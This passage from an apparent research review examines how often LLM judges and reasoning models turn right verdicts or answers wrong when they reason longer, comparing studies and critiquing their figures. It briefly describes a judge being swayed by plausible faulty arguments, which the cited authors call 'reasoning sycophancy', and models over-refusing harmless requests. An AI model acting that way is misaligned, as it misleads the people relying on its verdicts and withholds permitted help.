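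Safety is a milder case. On the safety questions in RM-Bench, the larger judge gained slightly, from 93.1% to 94.5%.

Laddha and colleagues tested small judges on maths, and many lost accuracy. But those judges had a reference answer, whereas the judges here had to work out which of two solutions was sound.

### A reward for fixing verdicts and a penalty for breaking them

*ADAGUARD* (Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail that counts reversals during training. The guardrail is a judge that checks a user's message against a list of policies and marks each one "compliance" or "violation". In its automatic mode, it labels each policy easy or hard and reasons only about the hard ones.

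Whenever the model reasons about a policy during training, the software also draws a separate verdict on the same message and policy with reasoning off. The two verdicts determine the basic reward:

| Verdict without reasoning | Verdict with reasoning | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | +1.5 |
| Right | Right | +1.0, or +0.8 if the training data label the policy easy |
| Wrong | Wrong | −0.75 |
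| Right | Wrong | −1.25 |

A reward based only on the final verdict would be the same for the first two rows, and the same for the last two. This scheme penalizes the model more for changing a right verdict to a wrong one than for failing to fix a wrong one. A second judge then adjusts the reward based on the quality of the reasoning.

Harmful reversals were still common. By the end of training, a model built on Google's Gemma4-E4B corrected about 23% of the verdicts it reasoned about and turned about 17% from right to wrong. One built on Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 4B corrected 20% and turned 18% from right to wrong. These are shares of all the verdicts each model reasoned about, including those that were wrong without reasoning. Since at least 23% of the Gemma model's verdicts were wrong without reasoning, at most 77% were right. Reasoning therefore turned at least 17/77, or about 22%, of its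 right verdicts wrong. The Nemotron model's share was about the same or higher.

This is less alarming than it looks because the model selected cases it predicted would be hard. Guessing would give 25% each way, which isn't far from either observed rate, and only a baseline from repeated runs could show how many of these changes are due to chance. Other AI models wrote the reference verdicts, which are least reliable on hard cases, so some of the "broken" verdicts may have been right.

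Without the special reward, the Gemma model soon reasoned about nearly every policy and had an F1 score of about 80. With the full reward, it scored the same while reasoning about only 37% of policies, so reasoning about the others must have made little net difference to the verdicts.

Kazemi Rad and colleagues also tested gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, a guardrail model from OpenAI, at three levels of reasoning effort. Its average F1 score was 90.5 at low effort, 90.0 at medium and 82.0 at high, while its average output grew from about 200 tokens to 570 and then 1,600. Lengthening the model's reasoning clearly lowered its score, whereas the OSReward judges improved slightly at higher effort. The F1 scores don't show how many correct verdicts turned wrong, and verdicts that the model never finished could explain part of the fall.

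### The measured rates side by side

The table lists h and r for each judge. Some studies don't give a full set of counts in their text, so the table shows limits calculated from their totals, marked "at most" or "at least". The figures in brackets for Wu and colleagues come from the less plausible of their two sets of counts.

| Study | Judge | Task | Harmful rate (h) | Rescue rate (r) | Method |
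|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jayarao and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | RewardBench, maths and code | 2% | 72–88% | Reasoning off and on |
| Jayarao and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | RewardBench, chat | 2% | 56% | Reasoning off and on |
| Jayarao and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | RewardBench, tricky chat | 6% | 56% | Reasoning off and on; h by subtraction |
| Wu and colleagues | Trained Qwen3-8B | RewardBench | 3% (8%) | 58% (91%) | First token and full reasoning |
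| Wu and colleagues | Trained Qwen3-8B | RM-Bench | 5% (5%) | 61% (60%) | First token and full reasoning |
| Wu and colleagues | Trained Qwen3-8B | JudgeBench | 18% (28%) | 55% (73%) | First token and full reasoning |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Three collections combined | at most 15% | at least 32% | Short explanation and full reasoning |
| Zhu and colleagues | Trained Qwen3-14B | RewardBench | at most 8% | at least 24% | First token, then reconsideration |
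| Kazemi Rad and colleagues | Trained Gemma4-E4B | Policies the model labelled hard | at least 22% | at least 28% | Separate verdict without reasoning |
| Kazemi Rad and colleagues | Trained Nemotron Nano 4B | Policies the model labelled hard | at least 22% | at least 24% | Separate verdict without reasoning |

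## How often do models abandon right answers in other tasks?

Researchers have studied problem-solving models in more detail than judges, often checking the answer at many points within one reasoning trace. On competition maths, about 3 to 5% of answers that are right early in the trace end up wrong, and models correct wrong answers two to five times as often as they abandon right ones. Studies that check after every step report much higher rates of abandonment, partly because they count any step where the answer happened to be right.

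### Lost answers in maths

Zhou, Rong and Lin forced an answer from small reasoning models every 512 tokens. They counted a trace as right early if any forced answer in the first 2,048 tokens was right, and they stopped every trace at 4,096. For four models they give enough counts to calculate both rates:

| Model | Right to wrong | Right to right | Wrong to right | Wrong to wrong | h | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
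| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 100 | 1,989 | 249 | 598 | 4.8% | 29% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11 | 253 | 34 | 69 | 4.2% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 8 | 252 | 37 | 70 | 3.1% | 35% |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 8 | 272 | 31 | 56 | 2.9% | 36% |

The first model attempted each of 367 problems eight times, and the others attempted each once. The counting rule slightly exaggerates the harm, because a trace had up to four chances to be right early and only one at the end.

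A stricter definition of a harmful reversal requires the model to give the same right answer at two checkpoints in a row before losing it. In a single run of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 10 of 367 traces met the looser definition and 8 met the stricter one. For a 7-billion-parameter version of the model, 9 of 262 traces met the looser definition and 3 met the stricter one. In most of the larger model's apparent reversals, then, the right answer didn't last for two checkpoints.

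Temporary losses were more common. In 40 of the 367 traces and 26 of the 262, the forced answer went from right to wrong at some point, but in most of these it was right again by the end.

Zhou, Rong and Lin also measured the risk without looking at how the original traces ended. They took 379 points at which the smaller model had a right answer and ran four new continuations from each. On average, the model lost the right answer in 3.6% of the continuations. At 348 of the points, it kept the answer in all four.

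Twelve of the 379 points came from traces that had originally ended wrong, and new continuations from those points were right only 48% of the time, compared with 98% for the rest. In the larger set of eight traces per problem, ten problems produced 40% of all the lost answers, so some problems evidently lead the model to abandon the right answer repeatedly.

Harder problems didn't clearly raise the rate. On OlympiadBench, where the small model's final accuracy was only 48.8%, 3.8% of all traces went from right to wrong, compared with 3.4% in the larger set. On AIME 2024, none of the 120 traces did, but this is weak evidence because only 12 of them had a right early answer. The true rate among such traces could be as high as 25%.

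### Checking after every step

Caldarella and colleagues split each reasoning trace at its line breaks and make the model answer before the reasoning starts and after each piece. They prompt each answer by adding the sentence "Oh, I suddenly got the answer to the whole problem" and the opening of a final answer. They report harmful overthinking as a share of all questions, not just those the model answered correctly at some step.

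They tested five models on six collections of questions about images. The harmful share ranged from 3.9% of questions, for a model trained to reason only when necessary, to 23.3%. They also tested two models on text alone, using the science questions in GPQA and the AIME 2025 problems:

| Model and test | Right without reasoning | Right after full reasoning | Right at some step | Right at some step, wrong at the end |
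|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, GPQA | 37.0% | 55.8% | 77.9% | 22.1% |
| InternS1, GPQA | 37.3% | 64.4% | 84.7% | 20.3% |
| Qwen3, AIME 2025 | 25.0% | 58.3% | 91.7% | 33.3% |
| InternS1, AIME 2025 | 11.1% | 38.9% | 72.2% | 33.3% |

The last column is the difference between the two before it. The paper's headline result is that stopping at the first right step improves accuracy by "up to 21%", though the largest gain is actually 23.3 points on the image tests and about 33 points on AIME. This gain is the same difference, and so equals the harmful rate. Caldarella and colleagues acknowledge that achieving it requires knowing the true answer. No stopping rule has achieved it.

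In the table, models ended up wrong on between 24 and 46% of the questions they had right at some step, many times the rate that Zhou, Rong and Lin found. The questions are harder, but the number of checkpoints also matters. Qwen3's AIME traces had 372 steps on average. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and 372 independent random guesses in that range would include the right one 31% of the time. A model's forced answers are neither random nor independent, so this isn't an estimate of the error, but it shows that even in open-ended maths, a model can be right at a checkpoint by luck when there are hundreds of them.

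A fairer comparison counts only the answer given before any reasoning as the early answer. By that measure, reasoning raised accuracy on GPQA by 18.8 points for Qwen3 and 27.1 for InternS1, so rescues must have outnumbered losses by at least that share of all questions. The AIME percentages are less reliable, because they can't come from answering each of the 30 problems once (58.3% of 30 is 17.5).

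Caldarella and colleagues also report that the chance of still being right falls to about 20% roughly 100 steps after the first right step. This can't describe typical traces, because averaged over the image tests, 66.5% of final answers were right and 10.1% of questions were harmful cases. That means models ended with the right answer on about 87% of the questions where they ever reached it. The traces still running after 100 steps are a small and unusually difficult group.

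One of their results does suggest that guessing isn't the whole explanation. Of the questions the model got right at some step, it later lost the right answer on 11% of the multiple-choice questions and 24% of the free-answer ones. Random guesses hit the right answer more often when there are only a few options, so guessing alone should have produced more losses on the multiple-choice questions. Caldarella and colleagues suggest that a fixed list of options keeps the model from drifting. But the free-answer questions may have been harder, and asking the same questions in both formats would separate the two explanations.

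### Is there a point where harm overtakes help?

Zhou, Ling and colleagues place such a point at about 7,000 tokens. These are some of the counts from their budget-forcing test, for a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on 60 AIME problems, with the accuracies they report:

| Budget | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 142 | 31 | not given |
| 4,000 | 87 | 52 | 46.5% |
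| 7,000 | 55 | 60 | not given |
| 8,000 | 43 | 61 | 53.8% |
| 12,000 | 24 | 79 | 55.8% |
| 16,000 | 11 | 83 | 54.9% |

According to the caption, each row counts all the changes from that budget up to 16,000 tokens. A later row therefore can't contain more changes than an earlier one, yet the right-to-wrong count rises from 31 to 83. The last row should be empty because there are no budgets after 16,000, but it lists 94 changes.

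The counts don't fit the accuracies either. Each change adds or removes one right answer, so the first row implies a net gain of 111 right answers on 60 problems. Accuracy rose from 28.2% at 500 tokens to 54.9% at 16,000, a gain of about 16 problems. The row for 12,000 tokens implies a net loss of 55 right answers, but accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. Reading each row of the full table as a separate stretch of the budget doesn't remove the mismatch, because the rows would then add up to a net gain of 108 right answers.

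The version published in July 2026 has the same table. A smaller problem is that one of the accuracies is 55.8%, which is impossible with one fixed answer to each of 60 problems. The nearest possible values are 55.0% and 56.7%.

These counts can't establish a turning point at 7,000 tokens. The paper's ratios of harmful to helpful changes in long traces, including those given earlier for natural and forced traces, should be read with the same caution because they are based on the same kind of count.

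Zhou, Rong and Lin found no sign of such a point in their longer runs on easier maths. They raised the limit for their smallest model from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens and followed the traces that were still running at the old limit. Accuracy among those traces rose by about 8 points, although the margin of error includes no change. Across all traces, 3.3% went from right to wrong, compared with 2.5% when the researchers cut the same traces at 4,096 tokens. Longer reasoning therefore turned a few more right answers wrong, but it did not make the answers worse overall.

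### Stopping sooner doesn't reliably help

If models lose right answers by reasoning too long, shorter reasoning might seem an obvious remedy. Caldarella and colleagues tested a simple rule that stops the model once its forced answer has stayed the same for a set number of steps:

| Rule | Accuracy | Average steps | Harmful share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No early stop | 66.5% | 17.2 | 10.1% |
| Stop after 5 steps without a change | 64.3% | 8.9 | 18.4% |
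| Stop after 2 steps without a change | 63.2% | 5.1 | 14.1% |

The fall in accuracy is plausible, but the rise in the harmful share is doubtful. Accuracy plus the harmful share gives the share of questions the model got right at some step. Cutting a trace short can't raise that total, yet it rises from 76.6% to 82.7% with the five-step rule. The rows may come from different traces or be averaged differently.

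Their comparison of two trained models is more favourable to short reasoning. DualMind-VLM, which learned to reason only when necessary, used about half as many steps as VL-Rethinker, which learned to reason more. It had nearly the same accuracy and a harmful share of 8.6% instead of 11.1%. The models differ in more than the length of their reasoning, however, so length may not explain the lower share.

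In a larger test, *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (a November 2026 audit) replayed ten stopping methods on traces from five models and eight sets of questions. It sorts the failures into three groups: the method stopped before the model had a reliable answer, the model had already lost a right answer for good, or the forced answer kept switching between right and wrong. The audit charts results for two of the models, and on both, stopping too soon was the most common failure for most methods.

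Stopping a model's reasoning early can sharply reduce its accuracy. On maths and science questions, a reasoning model built on Qwen3-8B scored 76.6% with its full trace. Its score fell to 28.6% when a separately trained module chose the stopping point, and to 72.7% with a method based on the model's confidence.

On two tests of factual accuracy, however, the same Qwen3-8B model scored 56.5% when the confidence-based method stopped it early, up from 54.0% with full reasoning. Unlike the gain in the study by Caldarella and colleagues, this one didn't depend on knowing the true answer. The other four models gained little or nothing from early stopping on these tests, and Qwen3.5-4B fell from 56.9% to 46.5% under the same method.

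Zhou, Rong and Lin tried to detect harmful reversals in advance with an alarm that reads the model's activations. They had planned to find at least 30 harmful traces but found 10 in the smaller model, so they moved to the larger one and found 9. After they set traces aside for training, only two harmful cases per model remained for the test, fewer than the three they required to report how well the alarm distinguished harmful traces from harmless ones. The alarm lowered overall accuracy by about 3 points for the smaller model and 4 for the larger one. Two cases per model are too few to establish whether a better alarm could catch harmful reversals.

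### What happens between the right answer and the wrong one

Zhou, Ling and colleagues sorted 80 right-to-wrong changes by hand. In 54, the model explicitly reconsidered a right answer and rejected it. In 16, it tried another valid method and made a mistake carrying it out. The other 10 came from degraded output.

These descriptions don't depend on the total number of changes, so they are more useful than the paper's counts. But they come from one model on one kind of problem, and the sample came from the same changes that the faulty table describes.

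Caldarella and colleagues had an AI judge sort 4,842 harmful cases from the image tests by cause, comparing the last point at which the answer was right with the finished trace. On questions that mainly require looking closely, models often misread the picture the second time. On more abstract questions, they more often drew a conclusion that didn't follow. In one example about a food web, the model rightly answered that krill would decrease if the gulls disappeared, but later changed its answer to herring, although it had written that herring would increase. Arithmetic was not the most common cause for any model on any collection.

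The audit also counts how often a forced answer changes while the written one stays the same, a problem noted earlier. In 14 traces where the forced answer went wrong and stayed wrong, the model visibly dropped its earlier answer in 4 and kept it in 7, while 3 were unclear. In one example of a real change of mind, a model answering a multiple-choice question first accepted both A and B, then thought of a possible exception for trade secrets and settled on B alone. Its forced answers became less accurate at that point and never recovered.

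### Decisions with two options

Maths answers differ from verdicts in that a judge usually has only two options. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) studied a more similar decision, whether to comply with a request or refuse it. They gave four open reasoning models 2,500 harmful requests, which a model should refuse, and 2,885 harmless ones, which it should answer. Four classifiers labelled each response as a refusal or not.

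To see what reasoning changed, they sampled 32 responses to each request with thinking off and 32 with it on, then compared the majority labels. The label stayed the same for 70 to 97% of requests, depending on the model and the set of requests. Comparing majorities removes much of the random variation in single runs.

Ri and colleagues conclude that reasoning mostly makes a model commit more of one kind of mistake and fewer of the other. Three models complied more often when they reasoned, which helped on harmless requests but not on harmful ones. The fourth, gpt-oss-20B, refused more often, with the opposite result. The paper shows the two directions of change only in a chart, so its text gives no rates for harmful changes or rescues.

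They also found that the outcome rarely changes after the first fifth of the trace. For each request, they took eight traces, cut them at several points and sampled eight responses from each cut. If q is the share of refusals among the eight, the disagreement is

4q(1 − q)

This measure is 0 when all the responses agree and 1 when they split evenly. Eight coin tosses would give 0.875 on average. The responses averaged below 0.2 at the first cut, about what one would get if 5% of them differed from the rest, and the average fell further at later cuts.

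If the model resumed its thinking after each cut, this result shows that the early part of the trace largely fixed the outcome. But the description of the method suggests that the model responded immediately. In that case, the result shows only that responses from the same cut agree with one another, and they could all differ from the response the model would have given after the full trace.

Ri and colleagues found separate evidence for an early decision by training a probe on the activations at the first token of the thinking, before the model had reasoned about the request in writing. The probe predicted the final decision with a score of 0.84 to 0.95, where 0.5 is chance. The signal became strong only near the end of the prompt. A similar predictor that saw only the first word the model wrote did little better than chance, so the probe wasn't relying only on that word. But the probe was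 still wrong in roughly 12 to 24% of cases, after adjusting for the balance of refusals and compliance, so some decisions could still have changed during the reasoning.

Between 15 and 34% of traces visibly switched from leaning towards refusal to leaning towards compliance, or the reverse. Ri and colleagues cut these traces before and after each switch and sampled 100 responses at each point. Between 71 and 92% of the switches had no statistically significant effect on the response. About three quarters happened when at least 95% of the responses already went the same way. Counting how often a judge writes "Wait" or argues for the other side would therefore be a poor way to count reversals.

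The audit of early stopping includes a task even closer to judging, HaluEval, in which a model decides whether another answer contains hallucinations, or made-up facts. The audit measured how often answers at later stopping points were wrong after a stopping method had produced a right one. The rate was between 3.1 and 6.8% for four models, but 20.6% for the reasoning model built on Qwen3-8B. The same model benefited from stopping early on factual questions. This measure differs from the harmful rate because it averages over several later points, and the model may recover by the end.

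Some of these changes are noise, which the audit estimated separately by sampling eight answers at random points in a trace. For the models and tests sampled this way, accuracy generally rose with more reasoning. Still, the average drop from an earlier point to a later one was about 1.2 percentage points larger than random variation could explain. This excess reached 3.6 points for gpt-oss-20B on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

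### What carries over to judges

The balance between losses and rescues probably carries over between tasks better than the rates do. In maths problem-solving, as in most of the judge studies, reasoning fixes more answers than it spoils. But the rescue rates of 29 to 36% in the maths traces aren't comparable with the 72 to 88% that Jayarao and colleagues' figures give for a judge on maths and code. The judge gave its early verdict before any reasoning, while the maths models had already generated up to 2,048 tokens, so the easy mistakes were mostly gone.

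Difficulty is likely to affect judges differently from models solving maths problems. A model stuck on an olympiad problem rarely has a right answer to abandon, but a judge stuck between two options will often have picked the right one by luck. This could explain why the harmful rate in the study by Wu and colleagues rose to 18% on JudgeBench, while the share of lost answers in maths stayed close to 3 or 4% on much harder problems.

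Unlike a model solving a problem, a judge also sees a candidate answer. That answer could make the judge more likely to keep its own result if the two agree, or it could mislead the judge with a plausible but faulty argument. None of these five studies tests either effect.

When a judge checks a single answer by solving the problem again, the effect of abandoning a right answer also depends on the answer being checked. Suppose the judge correctly works out 47 and then changes its answer to 41. If the student wrote 47, the verdict changes from "correct" to "incorrect", which is a harmful reversal. If the student wrote 53, the verdict rightly stays "incorrect". It would become wrong only if the judge switched to the student's own wrong answer. Abandoning right answers should therefore make judges reject good work more often than it makes them accept bad work.

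## Why does a judge abandon a verdict that was right?

Researchers have suggested four causes. A judge that reasons at length may start weighing points irrelevant to which answer is right. It may solve the problem itself, make a mistake, and reject a right answer because it differs from its own. It may recheck a sound verdict until it finds a reason to drop it. Or it may accept a plausible but faulty argument in the answer it is judging. A fifth possibility is that the change is random, because the same judge can reach different verdicts on the same case.

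The evidence for all five causes is thin, and much of it comes from models that answer questions rather than judge. Chance is also easy to mistake for one of the other four, so each of those needs a test whose result chance couldn't produce.

### What chance alone would produce

If chance explains the reversals, two reasoned verdicts on the same item should differ about as often as a quick verdict and a reasoned one, which the repeat-run baseline can test. Reversals should also cluster on close calls, as they did for the judge that Wu and colleagues trained.

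Chance can even lower accuracy if the two verdicts are generated at different temperatures. Suppose a judge assigns 80% probability to one of two possible verdicts on every item, and that verdict is right on 900 of 1,000 items. At temperature 0 the judge always gives the more probable verdict, so it gets 900 right. If it samples from those probabilities instead, about 180 of the 900 turn wrong and about 20 of the other 100 turn right. Accuracy drops from 90% to about 74%, although the probabilities haven't changed.

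Running both modes at temperature 0 doesn't fully solve this. The judge then writes nearly the same trace every time, but that trace may depend on a trivial early word choice, and a slightly different prompt might have led to the opposite verdict.

Still, chance doesn't explain everything, at least in maths. When Zhou, Rong and Lin restarted traces from points where the model had the right answer, it was far more likely to lose that answer if the original trace had lost it. Something in those problems, or in the reasoning up to that point, made a wrong answer more likely.

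### Reading a trace and changing it

In *Thinking in a Crowd*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) looked for causes by reading the models' reasoning traces. They gave Qwen3-8B and Tencent's Hunyuan-7B 6,828 multiple-choice questions, on topics from physics to figures of speech. With thinking switched on, Qwen corrected 10.9% of its answers and changed 1.1% from right to wrong. For Hunyuan, the figures were 20.5% and 7.5%. Among the answers that were right without thinking, 1.2% of Qwen's and 10.7% of Hunyuan's became wrong.

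They sorted the spoiled answers into five types:

- the model gets absorbed in a secondary detail and misses the main point
- it recalls a correct rule but applies it wrongly or too widely
- it reasons its way to the right answer and then gives a different one
- it relies on a false fact that it made up or misremembered
- it sees several readings of the question and fails to pick the most relevant

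No single type dominated. The first two were prominent in both models, and Hunyuan made more factual errors.

This classification has no category for chance. A trace that ends in a wrong answer nearly always contains a mistake, and a reader who looks for one will find it, whether or not the model would make it again. Zhao and colleagues also sorted only the failures, so their results can't show whether getting lost in detail is rarer in traces that end in a correct verdict. The maths traces that Zhou, Ling and colleagues sorted by hand have the same problem. Most of them contained an explicit rejection of the right answer. Ri and colleagues found that most visible changes of direction in a trace had no measurable effect on the outcome.

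To find out whether a step matters, a researcher has to delete or replace it, let the judge continue many times, and compare the verdicts with those from the unedited trace. Plausible explanations can fail this kind of test. *Opening LLM Judges* compared a common estimate of how much each component of a model contributes to a verdict with the effect of disabling that component. Across 41 judges, the correlation between the two was only 0.31, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

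### Weighing points that don't matter

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the effects of reasoning with three cases. In one, the quick judge chose the more detailed of two maths solutions, although that solution miscounted how many times 7 divides into a product. The reasoning judge did the count itself and chose the right solution. In another, both judges identified that one answer wrongly attributed the colour of Mars to copper oxide.

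Only the third case is a harmful reversal. The question was about testing a patient's sense of vibration with a tuning fork. The quick judge rightly preferred answer B, which chose option D. The reasoning judge complained that B had focused on the dominant arm and hadn't fully explained why a 128 Hz fork is better than a 256 Hz one. These complaints look like the irrelevant considerations Zhang and colleagues have in mind. But the judge also wrongly decided that option I was correct and marked B down for choosing D. That alone could have reversed the verdict, so the case fits at least as well with the idea that a judge marks answers against its own mistaken solution.

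The quick verdict had poor support too. The judge had written that D, G and I were all correct, and it preferred B because B was more detailed and committed to one answer. The quick verdict may have been right by luck, and a single pair of runs can't rule out chance.

If the judge did consider too many factors, its instructions may have contributed. They listed "helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity, and level of detail" as factors to consider, even though the question had only one right option.

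Zhao and colleagues tested distraction by placing a true but irrelevant statement before each question. Qwen's accuracy fell by about 1.5 points with thinking on and 0.8 with it off. Hunyuan's fell by half a point with thinking on and rose by about 3 points with it off. The irrelevant statements did more harm with thinking on, but not by much. A point that a judge raises itself could influence it more than one in the prompt.

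This explanation predicts that a narrower question will prevent reversals. To test this, a researcher could run the same judge many times, with and without reasoning, using both the broad prompt and a narrow one about only which final answer is right. Each prompt needs its own repeat-run baseline. If chance is responsible, the harmful rate should not exceed the baseline under either prompt. If the judge is looking too widely, the harmful rate should exceed the baseline by much more under the broad prompt than under the narrow one.

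### Marking against its own mistake

A judge that solves the problem itself and trusts its own answer will reject right answers to questions it gets wrong. It will seldom accept a wrong answer, because it would have to make the same mistake as the student.

In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 judges answer questions and mark other models' answers to the same questions. Whether a judge answered a question correctly was only weakly correlated with whether it marked correctly. After controlling for whether the answer being marked was correct, the correlation was below 0.3 in 25 of 33 combinations of judge and question set, and never above 0.5. The correlation would have been strong if judges always marked answers by comparing them with their own.

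Lin and colleagues then put the judge's own answer into the prompt as a reference. The correlation rose by about 0.35 on average and passed 0.5 in 22 of the 33 combinations. On MMLU Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions, adding the reference improved verdicts only for judges that could answer more than about half the questions correctly themselves. Lin and colleagues warn that a judge with a wrong reference may penalise a right answer.

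Their experiment shows that judges will grade by comparison with their own answer when the prompt presents that answer as the standard. The weak link beforehand suggests that they don't usually do this unprompted, or that seeing someone else's answer changes the one they work out. The direction of the judges' errors also counts against this explanation. On MMLU Pro, all 11 judges marked too many answers correct, by 11 to 22 percentage points.

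*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) provides a clearer case of wrong rejections. The judges assessed a stronger model's answers to coding problems or to ARC-AGI-2, puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from example grids and applies it to a new one. Claude Opus 4.5 could solve only 28.8% of the puzzles. It tended to reject right answers when it saw them without any argument in their favor, as one would expect from a judge that trusts its own failed attempt. But Gemini 3 Flash solved even fewer puzzles, 12.5%, and tended to accept wrong answers. Being weak at solving a problem therefore doesn't by itself make a judge too strict.

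When the stronger model explained its answer to a puzzle, the judge wrongly rejected answers less often but wrongly accepted them more often. The explanation may have supplied a rule the judge had missed, or just made the judge more inclined to agree. Elasky and colleagues didn't compare short reasoning with long, so we can't tell whether any of these errors replaced a correct verdict.

The losses that Laddha and colleagues found on maths are also hard to explain this way, because their judges had the reference answer in the prompt and didn't need to solve anything.

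A direct test would start with traces in which the judge gets a wrong result in its own working and then reverses a correct verdict. The researcher would correct that result in some copies, only reword the sentence containing it in others, and sample new continuations from that point. If the reversals happened by chance, both sets of copies should end in the wrong verdict equally often. If the judge's mistake caused them, correcting it should prevent most of the reversals.

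### Rechecking until the verdict changes

Many long traces contain repeated checks of something that is already right. *Revisiting Overthinking in Long Chain-of-Thought from the Perspective of Self-Doubt* (Peng, Ding and colleagues, 2025) calls this self-doubt. In that study, a second model labelled maths traces from a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 and found self-doubt in 62% of those on MATH-500, a set of competition problems.

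They then tried to reduce it with a prompt that told the model to check whether the question contained all the necessary information and, if so, to answer in as few tokens as possible:

| Question set | Self-doubt, usual prompt | Self-doubt, new prompt | Accuracy, usual prompt | Accuracy, new prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 5.9% | 17.2% | 94.2% | 95.2% |
| GSM8K-Zero | 13.5% | 10.1% | 72.9% | 89.6% |
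| MATH-500 | 62.0% | 38.2% | 92.4% | 93.6% |

Peng and colleagues attribute the higher accuracy mainly to correcting errors that overthinking had caused. But accuracy rose most on GSM8K-Zero, a set of very easy questions, where self-doubt hardly changed, and it also rose on GSM8K, where self-doubt nearly tripled. The new prompt clearly helped, but these figures don't show that less rechecking caused the gain.

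The nearest evidence on judges is a test in which Laddha and colleagues gave five judges different personas. The "strict" one was a highly critical academic reviewer. These are the judges' accuracies with and without that instruction:

| Judge | 10 tokens | 10 tokens, strict | 8,192 tokens | 8,192 tokens, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 88.22% | 86.86% | 87.61% | 75.70% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.79% | 86.67% | 83.70% | 78.34% |
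| Qwen3-4B | 87.56% | 89.02% | 87.81% | 87.71% |
| Phi-4 | 89.55% | 89.80% | 87.17% | 87.26% |
| Qwen3-14B | 89.51% | 89.38% | 87.93% | 87.75% |

The strict persona instruction had little effect on Phi-4-mini's quick verdicts but lowered its score by 12 points when it reasoned at length. Under that instruction, at least 13% of its correct quick verdicts must have turned wrong with long reasoning. Random sampling can't be the reason, because the model ran at temperature 0 throughout. Laddha and colleagues conclude that the instruction made the model second-guess correct verdicts and reject good answers.

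Besides encouraging doubt, the instruction told the judge to penalise vagueness, missing steps and incorrect terminology, while the main prompt told it to consider only the final answer. Phi-4-mini may have followed the persona and marked answers down for their presentation, which would mean it weighed points that don't matter. The penalty for missing steps probably doesn't explain the fall by itself, because two other personas also included it and the judge scored 86.47% and 87.44% with them. But only the strict persona added "If uncertain, lower the score", which could have encouraged the judge to reject answers without rechecking them. The effect isn't general, since three other judges hardly reacted.

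If rechecking is the cause, each additional check should raise the risk of a reversal. To test this, a researcher could stop a judge while its verdict is right and insert either a request to check again or a neutral sentence of the same length. If reversals happen by chance, they should be equally common after both. In a similar experiment on maths models, Zhou, Rong and Lin inserted a remark that the right answer was wrong, and the models usually recovered when they kept reasoning. A judge with only two verdicts to choose from may abandon a right one more easily.

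### Following the candidate's argument

Laddha and colleagues describe this pattern in Qwen2.5-3B, the judge that lost the most accuracy on maths. With long reasoning, it erred mostly on answers with partly correct working but a wrong final result, following the plausible steps to a wrong verdict. They call this "reasoning sycophancy" but give no counts.

Judges also accept wrong answers without reasoning at length. With 10 tokens, the three best judges made 60 to 65% of their errors this way. Reasoning can even help a judge reject a wrong answer that looks plausible. Llama-3.1-8B lost 10.2 points with 10 tokens when given a persona that told it to give partial credit, because it began accepting wrong answers with convincing working. With 8,192 tokens, it lost only 2.4 points.

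But an argument can overturn a right verdict. In another experiment, Laddha and colleagues ran three copies of Qwen3-4B at different temperatures and had them criticise one another's reasoning. When the copies disagreed at first, faulty reasoning from the others swayed the correct copy 35 to 40% of the time. That copy was often outnumbered two to one, so it may have switched partly because of the majority.

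Zhao and colleagues tested the effect of bad information on answering questions. One question asked which figure of speech appears in "nobody goes there anymore: it's too crowded". The right answer is a paradox, but a misleading statement defined a paradox as an exaggeration. Such statements lowered accuracy more when the models were thinking:

| Misleading statements | Qwen3-8B, thinking off | Qwen3-8B, thinking on | Hunyuan-7B, thinking off | Hunyuan-7B, thinking on |
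|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.35% | 96.22% | 70.09% | 83.06% |
| One | 76.20% | 79.87% | 69.70% | 71.15% |
| Two | 74.87% | 77.03% | 63.59% | 62.48% |

Models started out more accurate with thinking on, but misleading statements also reduced their accuracy by a larger proportion. After one misleading statement, Qwen lost 17% of its accuracy with thinking on and 12% with it off. Thinking was still the more accurate mode except when Hunyuan saw two misleading statements. The prompt presented the misleading statements as background information, which a model has some reason to trust, whereas a judge should treat a candidate's argument as a claim to test.

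When Elasky and colleagues added an independent critic to the stronger model's one-sided argument, three of their five judges accepted wrong answers less often, by 7 to 10 percentage points. The other two didn't benefit. They mostly summarised the critic's points and did less checking of their own than without a critic.

If the candidate's argument causes the reversals, showing the judge only the final answer, without the candidate's working, should prevent them. If the reversals are random, removing the working should make no difference beyond the noise in repeated runs. The direction of the reversals would also help to distinguish the causes. A judge that follows a bad argument accepts wrong answers, while one that trusts its own mistake rejects right ones. Anyone with item-by-item verdicts on single answers can calculate how often the judge reverses an initially correct verdict, separately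 for wrong and right answers.

### A right preference behind a wrong verdict

*Opening LLM Judges* (September 2026) tested 50 judges on part of LLMBar, a collection of answer pairs. In this part, the worse answer looks better on the surface. The judges agreed with the human labels only 45.6% of the time, even when results were averaged over both answer orders. A probe trained on the same judges' activations picked the right answer 84.6% of the time. This gap might seem to show that judges abandon information they already have.

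Length explains part of this, because always choosing the shorter answer would have scored 79.9%. After the researchers removed the influence of length, position and other surface features, the probe still scored 68.6%, compared with 50.7% for one trained on shuffled labels. The activations therefore contained information about the better answer that the verdict didn't reflect.

But *Opening LLM Judges* doesn't compare verdicts before and after long reasoning, so the judges may never have had a right verdict to abandon. The probe also learned which patterns go with the better answer from human labels that the judges didn't have. The paper distinguishes between information that a probe can decode, activations that change the verdict when edited, and information that the judge uses, and it claims evidence only for the first two.

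On JudgeBench, where Wu and colleagues found the highest rate of harmful reversals, the same kind of probe was right 54.8% of the time, and the judges' order-averaged verdicts were right 54.5% of the time. These results show no clear sign that the judges had a hidden preference for the right answer.

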